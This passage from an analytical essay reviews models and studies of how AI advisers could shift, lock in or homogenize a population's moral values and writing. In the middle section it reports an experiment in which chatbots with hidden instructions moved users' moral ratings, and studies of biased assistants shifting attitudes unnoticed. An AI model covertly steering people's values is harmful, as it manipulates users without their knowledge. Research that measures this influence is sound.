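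A shift this small is very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 6,300 people who take the advice and 6,300 who don't. (The number in each group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05².) People who don't take the advice may pick up the new attitude from friends who do. If they pick up half the shift, the difference between the groups falls from 0.05 to 0.025 standard deviations, and the trial needs about 25,000 people in each group.

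The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a similar problem in medicine in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). He distinguished why one person falls ill from why a population has a high rate of illness. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing sick people with healthy ones would conclude that lung cancer was genetic, because only inherited susceptibility would differ between them. In one of his real examples, middle-aged civil servants in London had higher blood pressure as a group than Kenyan nomads, though individuals varied by about the same proportion in both groups. Researchers had to compare the populations to explain the difference.

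A cause can have a large effect on a population and still explain little of the variation between individuals. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* reports that in a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. In the imagined country, if half the people took AI advice, a shift of 0.05 would explain less than 0.1% of the variation in people's sense of duty. Upbringing and religion would explain far more, even if AI were the reason the country had changed.

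Rose also compared two ways of preventing disease, which were finding and treating the people at high risk and lowering everyone's risk a little. Treating only those at high risk often misses most of the cases. Mothers under 30 were the least likely to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but there were so many of them that they had about half of all such babies. An individual guarantee resembles treating high-risk patients, since it protects people whom an AI system seriously mistreats. It would do little about an influence of a tenth of a point spread across everyone.

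The calculation assumes that everyone moves in the same direction. If advisers strengthened the sense of duty in people who already had a strong one and weakened it in the rest, the average might not change even as the population became more divided. Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, question whether Rose's approach is the best way to prevent obesity, because the distribution of weight has changed shape. *Incitement, genocide, genocidal terror, and the upstream role of indoctrination* applies Rose's model to violent beliefs but acknowledges that influence may also spread from the people at highest risk to everyone else.

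The total effect also depends on whether the shifts last. If AI moved opinion by 0.05 standard deviations every year and none of it wore off, an even split would become 84 to 16 in twenty years. If half of the earlier movement wore off each year, the split would never go much beyond 54 to 46. Opposing influences, such as a religious revival, could cancel even that shift.

A small average shift can hide large effects on a few people. The average also moves by 0.05 standard deviations if one person in twenty moves by a full standard deviation and nobody else moves, and support for the law then falls by nearly as much as when everyone moves slightly. Those few people might have good grounds to complain under an individual guarantee, but nobody could tell from the average that they existed.

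### Mistakes that people share

AI advice could also make the population worse at finding the truth without changing the average opinion. The average of many people's guesses is often accurate because their mistakes cancel out. People who consult the same advisers may make the same mistakes, which don't cancel out.

Suppose *n* people estimate something factual, such as how many hours a week it takes to look after a frail parent. Their errors are of similar size, and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of all the estimates is then only as precise as the average of

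*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.01, a hundred people are worth about 50 independent ones, a thousand are worth about 91, and a million are worth about 100. However many people join in, they are never worth more than 1/*r*.

Averaging removes the errors people make separately but leaves any error they share, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how much can be learned from sources whose errors are related and found the limits "remarkably low". *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies their formula to panels of AI judges.

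A correlation of 0.01 would be too small to notice in any pair of people. If you knew that one woman had overestimated the hours, you could infer almost nothing about her neighbour's estimate. Both women could also have received careful, honest advice.

Using different advisers would help, provided they made different mistakes. If five advisers each served a fifth of the public and their errors were unrelated, the limit would rise from 100 to 500. *Decision System Engineering* reports that panels of AI models from different families agree with human raters better than one strong model does, but also that different models' errors are correlated. So five companies' products may raise the limit less than five independent advisers would.

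The formula is about averages, and *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) warns that it doesn't settle how well a majority vote works. Suppose a million people are each right 60% of the time. On 1% of questions they all copy one answer, which is also right 60% of the time, and on the rest they judge independently. The correlation between any two of them is 0.01, so by the formula they are equivalent to about a hundred independent people. Yet their majority is right on about 99.6% of questions, compared with about 98% for a hundred independent people. The million lose this advantage if the shared influence instead nudges everyone slightly on every question. A consistent habit in AI advice seems closer to this second kind of influence.

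Page, a social scientist who studies groups, makes a related point about variety. He argues in *Making the Difference* (2007) that when people predict something together, the variety of their methods matters as much as their accuracy. The argument rests on an identity that Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, write out. The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. The variance is the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average. Suppose the true number is 50 and two people guess, first alone and then with the help of AI:

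| | Guesses | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the pair's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40 and 60 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| With AI | 55 and 55 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

AI halves each person's error, so each is right to use it, but the average of the pair's guesses gets worse. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) defines a crowd as wise if combining its members' judgments gives a smaller expected squared error than picking one member's judgment at random. The unaided pair is wise by this definition, but the aided pair isn't, because its average is no better than either member's guess.

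More variety doesn't always help. Guesses of 60 and 80 have the same average as guesses of 50 and 90, though the second pair has four times the variance. The identity still holds, because the average squared error rises by as much as the variance does. Nobre and Fontanari asked 105 students to guess how many sweets were in a jar, then drew 10,000 random groups of guesses at each of several group sizes. Groups with more varied guesses were no more accurate. Romaniega (2023) also criticises using the identity to argue for diversity. The benefit of a sufficiently accurate AI would also outweigh the loss of variety. If the two people had guessed 30 and 60 alone and both guessed 52 with AI, the AI would have made both their individual guesses and their average more accurate.

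All of this assumes there is a right answer, and some moral questions may not have one. It applies most clearly to the facts behind a moral view, such as how much strain carers are under. But it also affects how far people can trust a moral consensus. If 50 million people agree after consulting the same few advisers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

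### Copying from a few sources

So far the advisers have only changed people's opinions or errors, but they could also reduce the number of different values people hold. In a simple model of this, *N* people chosen at random from a large population act as sources for the next round. Each person then copies the values of one randomly chosen source. Variety is the chance that two randomly chosen people hold different values.

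Two people can differ after copying only if they copied different sources, which has a probability of 1 − 1/*N*, and if those sources differed. So each round multiplies variety by 1 − 1/*N*:

| Number of sources | Variety left after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 11% | almost none |
| 20 | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

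Once a population is large, its size does not affect how fast it loses variety. If people copy from five sources, a country of 300 million loses variety as fast as a town does.

Variety lasts longer when people spread themselves more evenly among the sources, because the loss in each round depends on the chance that two people copied the same one. If there are a thousand sources but half the population copies the most popular, that chance is about one in four, and variety falls as fast as it would with only four equally popular sources. About 6% would be left after ten rounds. So a long list of AI advisers would protect variety only if people used many of them.

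Nobody in this model pushes values in any direction. The population's values become more alike through random drift, and luck determines which ones survive. If the sources also shared a leaning, the population's values would both become more alike and shift toward that leaning.

Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who modeled culture mathematically in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), called it "one-to-many transmission" when a teacher or leader passes a trait to a large group. A new trait can spread very fast this way, and the group can become much more uniform than if children learned only from their own parents. An AI adviser with hundreds of millions of users would be an extreme case. But unlike a teacher, who usually gives the whole class one lesson, an AI system can give each person a different answer. If its answers varied as much as people's own opinions, the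 system would count as many sources in the model, even if one company ran it.

New ideas would also stop variety from disappearing. Suppose that in each round one person in ten ignores the five sources and comes up with something nobody else has thought of. The chance that two people differ then settles at about 54%, or about 9% if only one person in a hundred does this. So it matters whether people keep writing and arguing for themselves, as Farrell and colleagues assume they will.

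The losses also compound only if the sources change between rounds by learning from earlier copies. If the population always copied from five fixed sources with five different values, the chance that two people differed would fall to 80% and stay there. AI models could compound the losses, because companies retrain them on recent text and on users' ratings.

### AI that learns from the people it advises

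*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop as a problem about confidence. One AI system and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. *N* now counts the people and the AI. Each person measures the number repeatedly, with random error, and has a best guess and a degree of confidence in it. In every round, the AI combines everyone's beliefs, and each person combines the AI's latest belief with their own measurements. People don't talk to one another.

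The problem comes from double counting. People and the AI each treat the other's beliefs as independent evidence, although those beliefs are partly based on their own.

To find out when this gets out of hand, follow some confidence around the loop. Suppose each of the *N* − 1 people gains one unit. The AI discounts each unit by its level of trust in people and adds them up, so it gains *N* − 1 times that trust. Each person then discounts the AI's gain by their own level of trust in the AI. After one trip around the loop, a person's one unit has become

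(*N* − 1) × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI.

If the result is below 1, the echo weakens with each trip, and fresh measurements eventually bring everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so people soon give almost no weight to new evidence and the error in their shared belief persists. After fifty trips, one unit grows to about 117 at 1.1 and shrinks to about 0.005 at 0.9. Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times on each side of the threshold of 1 and 15 times exactly on it. Every run at 1.1 settled on a false value.

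The threshold looks easy to cross. With a hundred people and one AI, both levels of trust need only exceed 0.1, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. With a million people, both need only exceed 0.001.

But this depends on the AI adding up everyone's confidence. If it treated the whole population as a single source, it would give each person a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), and population size would cancel out. The effect would then require people to give the AI's belief more weight than its stated confidence justified. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each person usually falls as a group grows. Their example is a poll of five million people that sways a reader less than a talk with five friends.

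The result also shows only that the final belief won't be exactly right. In a large population, the error that gets locked in could be tiny, because the early shared guess already averages many measurements. The error would be serious if the measurements shared a bias, but the model assumes their errors are independent. The loop could also fail to start if people accounted for the AI having learned from them, or if the AI had good evidence of its own.

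Qiu and colleagues simulated how opinions might change among 100 people, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The starting opinions covered four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The same model also played an authority, which read the group's opinions and announced a belief of its own. The simulated people then updated their opinions. They were instructed to regard the authority as an expert and were not told that its belief was based on their own opinions.

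Another model represented each opinion as a number from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, opinions on each of the four topics had converged near either 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring averaged near the middle of the scale at first and ended around 0.9. Eight runs gave similar results.

The move to the extremes may be largely due to the instructions, which required the simulated people to state a belief in fewer than ten words, take "an unambiguous stance", and avoid calling the issue complex. The authority had to choose one existing opinion and could not report the range. The simulation also left out conversations with friends and new evidence, both of which would influence real people. It shows that language models can behave like the mathematical loop under favourable conditions, which is weak evidence about people.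 Qiu and colleagues, who also looked for falling variety in real ChatGPT conversations, describe their evidence as preliminary.

### How far a company could move its users

None of these models measures how much influence a particular company has. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a way to do this. For each action a company could take, such as changing its ranking algorithm, it calculates how far users would move, on average, from where they are now. The company's performative power is the largest of these averages.

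Suppose an AI company could put the carer's burden first, put the duty to the parent first, or shuffle the order. If these changes would move its users' opinions by an average of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 standard deviations respectively, its performative power over them is 0.05, the largest of the three, even if it never makes any of these changes.

A company with this kind of power can improve its predictions in two ways. A video platform can learn more about what its viewers like, or it can change what they like to make them easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company can't gain much from steering if its performative power is low. The gain is at most four times that power, multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the company's prediction score is to changes in the data. Ammann draws on this idea in the example of a recommendation company that profits by changing what its users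 want.

Their model of competition is somewhat reassuring. In it, people change their behaviour to get a good result from a company's algorithm, as video makers do when they change their videos to rank higher. They will make only as much effort as the service's advantage over their next best option is worth to them, so good alternatives limit the company's power. The company has more power if it can treat each user differently. If two companies offer perfect substitutes, the power of each can fall to zero, because people go to whichever demands less of them.

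AI advice may not fit that model. The video makers know what the algorithm demands and what they give up to meet those demands. A woman who asks about her father can't easily tell which way each adviser leans, and may prefer the one that leans. Measuring each company's power separately can also miss the effect of a habit they all share. Suppose four companies each advise a quarter of the population and could each move their own users by 0.05. Each company's power over the whole population is only about 0.0125, but if all four adopt the same habit, the population moves by 0.05. Hardt and colleagues show that colluding companies' powers add up this way. Companies that trained their systems on similar data might get the same effect without colluding.

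The measure also doesn't account for direction. A company that moved half its users up by 0.05 and the other half down by 0.05 would score the same as one that moved everybody up by 0.05. So we can't tell from high performative power whether a population would drift, homogenize or polarize.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) adds that the measure can be used to judge what a company has done as well as what it could do. Both uses require researchers to estimate what users would have done otherwise. Hardt and colleagues suggest starting from studies of how much more often people click on an item when a platform puts it first. The platform could swap the first two items for everybody, so its power is at least as large as the effect of that swap. This method assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect other viewers. That may be reasonable for advertisements, but it fails for moral opinions,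 which people pass on to their families.

### A population that looks different although few members changed

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) reports a more puzzling result from a society made up entirely of simulated people. Atif and colleagues built about 1,200 personas from real answers to the World Values Survey. Each had traits such as a country, a job and a religion, and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The personas held nearly 3,900 conversations about subjects such as the retirement age, and kept a memory of earlier ones. The researchers repeated the simulation with three language models and used a fourth to judge which values each persona expressed.

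Few personas changed over their conversations, even by the stricter of two standards, but the population ended up looking very different from the survey:

| Model playing the personas | Personas that drifted | Traditional and survival-minded: assigned → at the end | Balanced on both scales: assigned → at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 10.3% → 18.4% | 19.8% → 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 10.3% → 37.2% | 19.8% → 7.7% |
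| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4% | 10.3% → 39.2% | 19.8% → 6.6% |

The collective change is too large to be the sum of the small individual changes. With Gemma, the traditional and survival-minded group grew by 29 percentage points. It would have grown by only about six if every persona that drifted had joined it.

Most of the distortion was there from the start. Atif and colleagues measured drift against each persona's first two conversations, when more than half of the personas already failed to express their assigned values. When the researchers removed the demographic details from a smaller set of 82 personas and left only the assigned values, the share that expressed those values correctly rose from 44% to 71% with GPT-4o and from 32% to 39% with Gemma. So the demographic details seem to have led the models to replace the assigned values with assumptions about what such a person would think.

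The study therefore provides little evidence about how conversation changes people. It is more relevant to cases in which AI speaks for them. If citizens let AI systems write their letters to a newspaper or answer a public consultation, the letters could misrepresent the country's values even if no citizen had changed their mind. Comparing the letters with the writers' own beliefs would reveal the problem. Tracking each writer's letters over time would miss it, because the letters would be consistently wrong from the first one.

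## What studies show about AI's effect on values and their variety

Whether AI moves people in a common direction is a separate question from whether it makes them more alike. Either can happen without the other, so evidence about one tells us little about the other. Researchers have found that conversations with AI can move people in a common direction, at least briefly, and that writing is becoming more uniform. There is little evidence so far that people's values are converging.

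### A shift that was gone by the next task

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the imagined case of the AI advisers. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice on strangers' real dilemmas, taken from Reddit. In one, a 23-year-old who does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease on a place two hours away. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each one.

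Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people reason without recommending an action or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The questionnaire describes people who care about different things, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how closely each person resembles them. Rahman and colleagues used the answers to calculate how much more weight each respondent gave to personal values, such as independence and achievement, than to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

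People who talked to a chatbot moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than people who only read. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations for Gemini, 0.46 for Claude and 0.51 for ChatGPT, or seven to ten times the shift of 0.05 that could decide a close vote. Most of the change came from higher ratings for achievement and status, and people did not report caring much less about others. After the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, which is consistent with no effect.

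The comparison isolates the effect of conversation and can't show the effect of AI as a whole, because the control group also read AI text and any influence of that text would be missing from the result. Conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading, and the extra thinking time might account for some of the shift. Nobody discussed the dilemma with a human, so we don't know whether ten minutes with a sensible friend would have had the same effect.

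Rahman and colleagues suspect that the shift reflects the models' own values, because earlier audits found that commercial models lean towards the outlook of rich Western countries, where people give more weight to personal interests. The three chatbots shifted values in almost the same direction, which is consistent with this explanation. But the researchers didn't test whether the chatbots had dwelt on personal considerations. Another possible explanation is that having an attentive assistant ask for your views makes achievement and status feel more important for a while, whatever the assistant's leanings.

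It's also unclear what the fading means. The third task typically took about six minutes, so the shift may have worn off quickly. But that task was about a different dilemma, and if the change in priorities was tied to the subject of the conversation, it might have returned as soon as the person thought about the tenancy agreement again.

Even a shift that lasts half an hour could matter if people make decisions during it. Suppose the woman in the imagined case consults an AI once a day, and each conversation moves her values by 0.4 standard deviations for half an hour. Averaged over the whole day, the shift is less than 0.01, which no survey would pick up. Yet she would make any decision in that half hour under the full 0.4 shift, and some decisions, such as signing a contract with a care home, have effects that last much longer. It is unclear whether the shift would change her decisions.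 Rahman and colleagues deliberately didn't score which side people's advice took, and Maier and colleagues detected no effect of AI advice on an actual choice about giving lottery winnings to charity.

### When the chatbot is trying to persuade

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. They discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated every act again straight away, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

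| Average rating of how immoral the acts were | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chat about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues report large effects for these changes, from about 0.7 to 2.3 standard deviations. They report much smaller effects on their overall index, which measures how far a rating moved in the direction the chatbot pushed, as a share of the first rating. Immediately after the conversation, the index averaged 9%, against −2% in the control condition, a reported effect of 0.18. After two weeks, the averages were 16% and 3%, and the effect was 0.41.

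The chatbot in the experiment always pushed towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. This is a problem because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. For example, a person who gives the manager an 8 in an irritable moment will probably give a lower number next time. Even a chatbot with no persuasive power would therefore have seemed to succeed.

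The overall index doesn't avoid this problem. A fall from 8 and a rise from 2 both count as successes for acts that people discussed with the persuasive chatbot, but for the control acts these changes have opposite signs and partly cancel out.

Teng and colleagues therefore ran a better comparison, matching the discussed acts with control acts that had started on the same side of the scale. The immediate effect survived in both directions, though only narrowly for leniency. The two-week result looks less secure. Control ratings that began above 5 had also fallen by then, although no chatbot had argued about those acts. Ratings of the discussed acts held steady over the same period, which the researchers take as evidence of lasting persuasion. But if the control ratings were falling towards them, the gap between the two was closing. The researchers measured these changes from just after the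 chat, but they should have compared how far each set of ratings had moved since before it.

The control conversation was also about a different subject, so some of the immediate effect may come from spending five minutes thinking about the act. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence because participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, but this is indirect evidence at best.

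So a chatbot that sets out to change a moral judgment can probably do so for a while, though it's uncertain how long the change lasts. This is compatible with the fading that Rahman and colleagues saw. Teng and colleagues asked again about the same eight acts, and a person might keep a new opinion about nepotism even if their general priorities soon returned to normal. A society's morals could change a good deal through such opinions.

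Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science Advances* by Williams-Ceci and others, which found that biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues, even after a warning about the bias. In similar work that Rahman and colleagues describe, most participants didn't notice the influence, and an interactive assistant shifted attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. This gives some support to Rahman and colleagues' own finding that conversation has more effect than reading.

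In all the experiments with a persuasive or biased AI, the researchers chose which way the AI would push people's views, and the AI either hid this or pressed those views on people as they wrote. A guarantee that protects individual minds would forbid most of this, and many of the tactics used in trials of political persuasion. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' study are a harder case for such a guarantee because they were instructed to be neutral.

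### Which way ordinary chatbots lean

If nobody chooses a direction, the direction depends on the chatbots' habits. Three researchers at the University of Waterloo, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, found one such habit, a preference for whatever already exists. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of their test questions. A political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot says no. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot says to keep it.

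The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this type, about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers in all. The chatbots favoured going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between the chatbots explained only 6% of the variation, so the pattern seems to be shared, and two newer models from 2026 showed it too. The researchers found no strong sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating.

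Some preference for existing policy is reasonable, because change is disruptive and people may have planned around the old rule. But such disruption seems unlikely to justify a 36-percentage-point gap across so many different trade-offs, and the test questions didn't tell the chatbots how disruptive a change would be.

Unlike the lean in the imagined case, this one has no fixed moral direction. Suppose one country requires grown children to pay towards their parents' care and its neighbour doesn't. The same chatbot would tend to support the law in the first country and oppose it in the second. The difference between the two countries would survive, but reformers in both would find it harder to win people over. If moral movements are as fragile as Christopher Brown's account of abolition implies, this could do more damage than a small push in one moral direction. Wynes, quoted in University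 of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), suggests that individuals ask the chatbot to make the case for doing something new, but someone who doesn't know about the lean has no reason to ask.

The chatbots have less in common on other questions. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested several models on 50 public policy questions. When the researchers told a model to argue for one side, it did so whatever its own position. When they posed a hypothetical, Grok moved towards its own opinion, while GPT, Ministral and Qwen remained more compliant, and Sonnet and Muse showed little of either tendency. When a user asked for help with a real decision, every model complied even less, but its own opinion had no more influence than before.

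As Maier and colleagues also found, a chatbot's stated opinions don't reliably predict its advice. The result slightly weakens the imagined case, because models that depart from compliance in different ways won't all steer a population in the same direction. The preference for the status quo is a better example of an unplanned habit that several companies' chatbots share.

Both of these studies measured answers, and nobody has shown that the people who receive such answers become more attached to existing laws.

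### Writing has become more uniform

The best evidence that AI reduces variety concerns how people write. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) examined more than 880,000 texts, mostly short stories on Reddit, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. For each month, they calculated how much the texts varied in complexity. The variance fell in all three groups after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Among the abstracts it had already been falling, and it then fell faster.

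A decline after a launch date could have many causes, so Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict later variance. It did for the stories and the abstracts but not for the news articles, perhaps because newsrooms have their own standards of style. The Reddit result needs some caution because the test used the previous 20 months to predict each month, and ChatGPT had existed for only about 24 of the 83 months in the data.

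An experiment makes the causal claim more convincing. The researchers took stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish them. Meaning hardly changed, according to an automatic measure of similarity, but the variance in complexity usually fell, by 21% to 50% where the drop was statistically significant. In at least one case it rose: when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, their variance increased by nearly a quarter. These models are far behind today's, and newer ones may polish text differently.

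Polishing also removed clues about the writers. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess people's personality or moral values from their writing, using texts by people who had separately answered questions about those traits. On moral values, the programs scored 0.64 with the original texts and 0.58 with the polished ones. Random guessing would score 0.52, so polishing removed about half of the programs' advantage over chance. The programs also erred in particular directions, more often labeling Republicans as Democrats and rating writers as older and more concerned with morality than they were.

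Some of the clues that the paper counts as lost barely changed. For example, people who value loyalty use slightly more words about friends, and this correlation fell from 0.075 before rewriting to 0.060 after. The first figure was statistically significant and the second wasn't, but the difference between them is tiny. The link between religious words and a concern with purity was as strong after rewriting as before.

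After a model altered the texts, a reader could learn less from them about the writers' values, but this isn't evidence that anyone's values changed. The writers had answered the questions about their values beforehand, so their values were the same whichever version a program read. The loss could still matter for moral change, because people notice shifts in their own views partly by comparing themselves with others. If the letters and posts of a woman's neighbours all sound alike, she may overestimate how far they agree with her.

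The loss of variety may also compound, because models learn from text that earlier models helped to write. Research covered in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) found that variety declines when models train on machine-written text, and that making their output more random isn't enough to restore it.

### Less information than a web search, but more than before

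People could all write in the same style and still know and believe many different things. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured variety of information directly. They gave 27 language models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They then broke the answers into about 70 million separate claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and compared the result with claims from the top 40 pages of a Google search on each topic.

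Their measure of variety comes from ecology, where researchers use it to count species. If *p* is the share of all claims that belong to one group, the score is

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*),

with the sum taken over all the groups. The score is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. A model that makes four different claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it scores only 1.2, although it still makes four claims.

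Every model scored lower than the search. GPT-5 did best, averaging 2,621 against the search's 3,110, which makes it 15.7% less varied. (The University of Copenhagen's press release on the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly gives this figure as 18.7%, which is how much more varied the search was than GPT-5.) The real gap is probably wider, because the search results were so varied that 40 pages captured less of their full range.

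More encouragingly, newer models produced more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, and two of the most recent, Gemma 3 and GPT-5, made the largest gains. Models also scored about 70% higher for variety on average when they could draw on web pages. Wright and colleagues point out that this benefit depends on people continuing to write those pages. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, and the researchers think this may be because larger models memorise more.

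The comparison describes what is available to a whole population, and no single person reads 40 web pages or asks a question in 200 ways. If most people who search look only at the first two or three results, the score overstates the diversity of the information they see. But each chatbot's score covers only that chatbot, and people who use different ones will see more between them. The score also counts both true and false claims, so a search that returned a dozen conspiracy theories would be rated as diverse.

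Wright and colleagues found a different kind of narrowing when they compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in several languages. On topics from five of eight countries, the models reflected the English articles more than those in the local language, and they didn't reliably favor the local-language articles for any country. The requests were in English, so this may be less true for someone who asks in Hindi or Portuguese. But this narrowing could affect values more than the overall count does, since people in different countries disagree about what their history means as well as about what happened.

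### What people type into chatbots

Qiu and colleagues, who modelled how trust between people and AI could lock in a false belief, also tested whether the ideas people bring to a chatbot become less varied. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to share what they typed in return for free access. They reasoned that if models repeat people's ideas back to them, variety should fall further each time OpenAI introduces a new version. Variety did drop suddenly and lastingly after some new versions, which fits their hypothesis, but other results counted against it.

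Many things may affect the variety of conversations at once, which would explain the mixed results. People who chose a free service that recorded everything weren't typical of ChatGPT's users, and the mix of people and tasks could change from month to month. A new version that was better at programming would attract programmers, and the conversations would become more alike without anyone's ideas narrowing. No comparable group of people kept the old version. What people type is also only a rough guide to what they believe, since most don't reveal their moral views when they ask for help with a spreadsheet.

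To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would need to ask the same people, outside the chatbot, about their values before and after its version changes.

### Whether people's values are converging

Rahman and colleagues asked people about their values outside the chatbot and checked whether the answers became more alike. They measured how far each participant's pattern of values was from the average pattern of the others in the same condition. Within that distance, they separated which values a person puts first from how sharply the person ranks them. Some people rate everything about equally, while others put independence far above tradition.

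They found no sign that people's values were converging. Straight after the conversations, people's rankings had become slightly more different from one another than the control group's had. By the third task, this difference between the groups had disappeared.

But people came to differ less in how sharply they ranked their values. By the third task, this variation had shrunk by 39% of its original size relative to the control group, partly because variation increased overall among the people who had only read. Oddly, the effect appeared only after the average shift towards personal values had faded. If the result holds up in a larger study, it means that a population's average can return to where it started while its spread does not, so researchers who tracked only averages would conclude too early that values were back to normal.

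The study did not detect convergence on particular values, but 200 people are too few to rule it out. One of the researchers' measures represents each person's values as a direction around a circle. The spread of these directions would have had to change by about 23 degrees for the study to detect it reliably. The observed spread narrowed by about 5 degrees, and the true narrowing could be much larger or zero.

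Each chatbot gave different participants very similar replies about a given dilemma, averaging 0.88 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The participants' own messages scored only 0.49 to 0.56, though some of this gap is an artefact, because longer texts on one subject tend to score as more alike. People who had talked to a chatbot borrowed words and ideas from it when they then wrote their advice, but their advice was no more uniform than the control group's.

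This seems to be partly because people took up what was specific to their own conversations. The advice they gave resembled the parts of the chatbot's replies that other people hadn't received, which were presumably answers to their own questions. This counts against the simplest version of the homogenization worry, that giving people the same advice makes them more alike. The finding may not hold for users who ask one question and accept the first answer, because the study required at least five messages, and everyone's first message was the same.

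Teng and colleagues designed a chatbot to push people's moral judgements towards the middle of the scale, and their experiment shows what convergence would look like. Among the 26 people who judged some acts severely and others mildly, the average gap between the two shrank from 4.3 points to 2.7 in a single session, though regression to the mean probably caused some of that change. A chatbot that did this to a whole country would leave it with few strong moral opinions, but might hardly change the average. No evidence suggests that ordinary chatbots behave like this.

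Long-running surveys don't yet show how AI affects values. The World Values Survey figures that Hanson discusses end in 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released, so they show only the trend before chatbots, when values in different countries were diverging. If that divergence stopped over the next decade, AI would be one of several possible causes.

### Why culture might resist

Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution and is one of Brinkmann's co-authors on *Machine culture*, is sceptical of claims that digital technology easily reshapes what people think. In his book *Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age* (2019), he argued that people check what they hear against what they already believe, and are choosier about whom they copy than many accounts of social influence assume. On this view, a woman with firm convictions about her father's care will ignore an adviser whose suggestions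 go against them, and people who take the advice were often already inclined to agree with it.

Acerbi's other reason is that people remember and retell some kinds of content, such as threats and gossip, better than others, no matter who first passes it to them. In an experiment published in 2023, he and Joseph Stubbersfield had a language model retell stories repeatedly and found that it favoured much the same kinds of content as people do. If models share these biases because they learned from human writing, AI may spread much the same kinds of ideas that spread before it. That would make it less pressing to worry, as Kulveit and colleagues do, about ideas that suit machines better than people, at least for models like today's.

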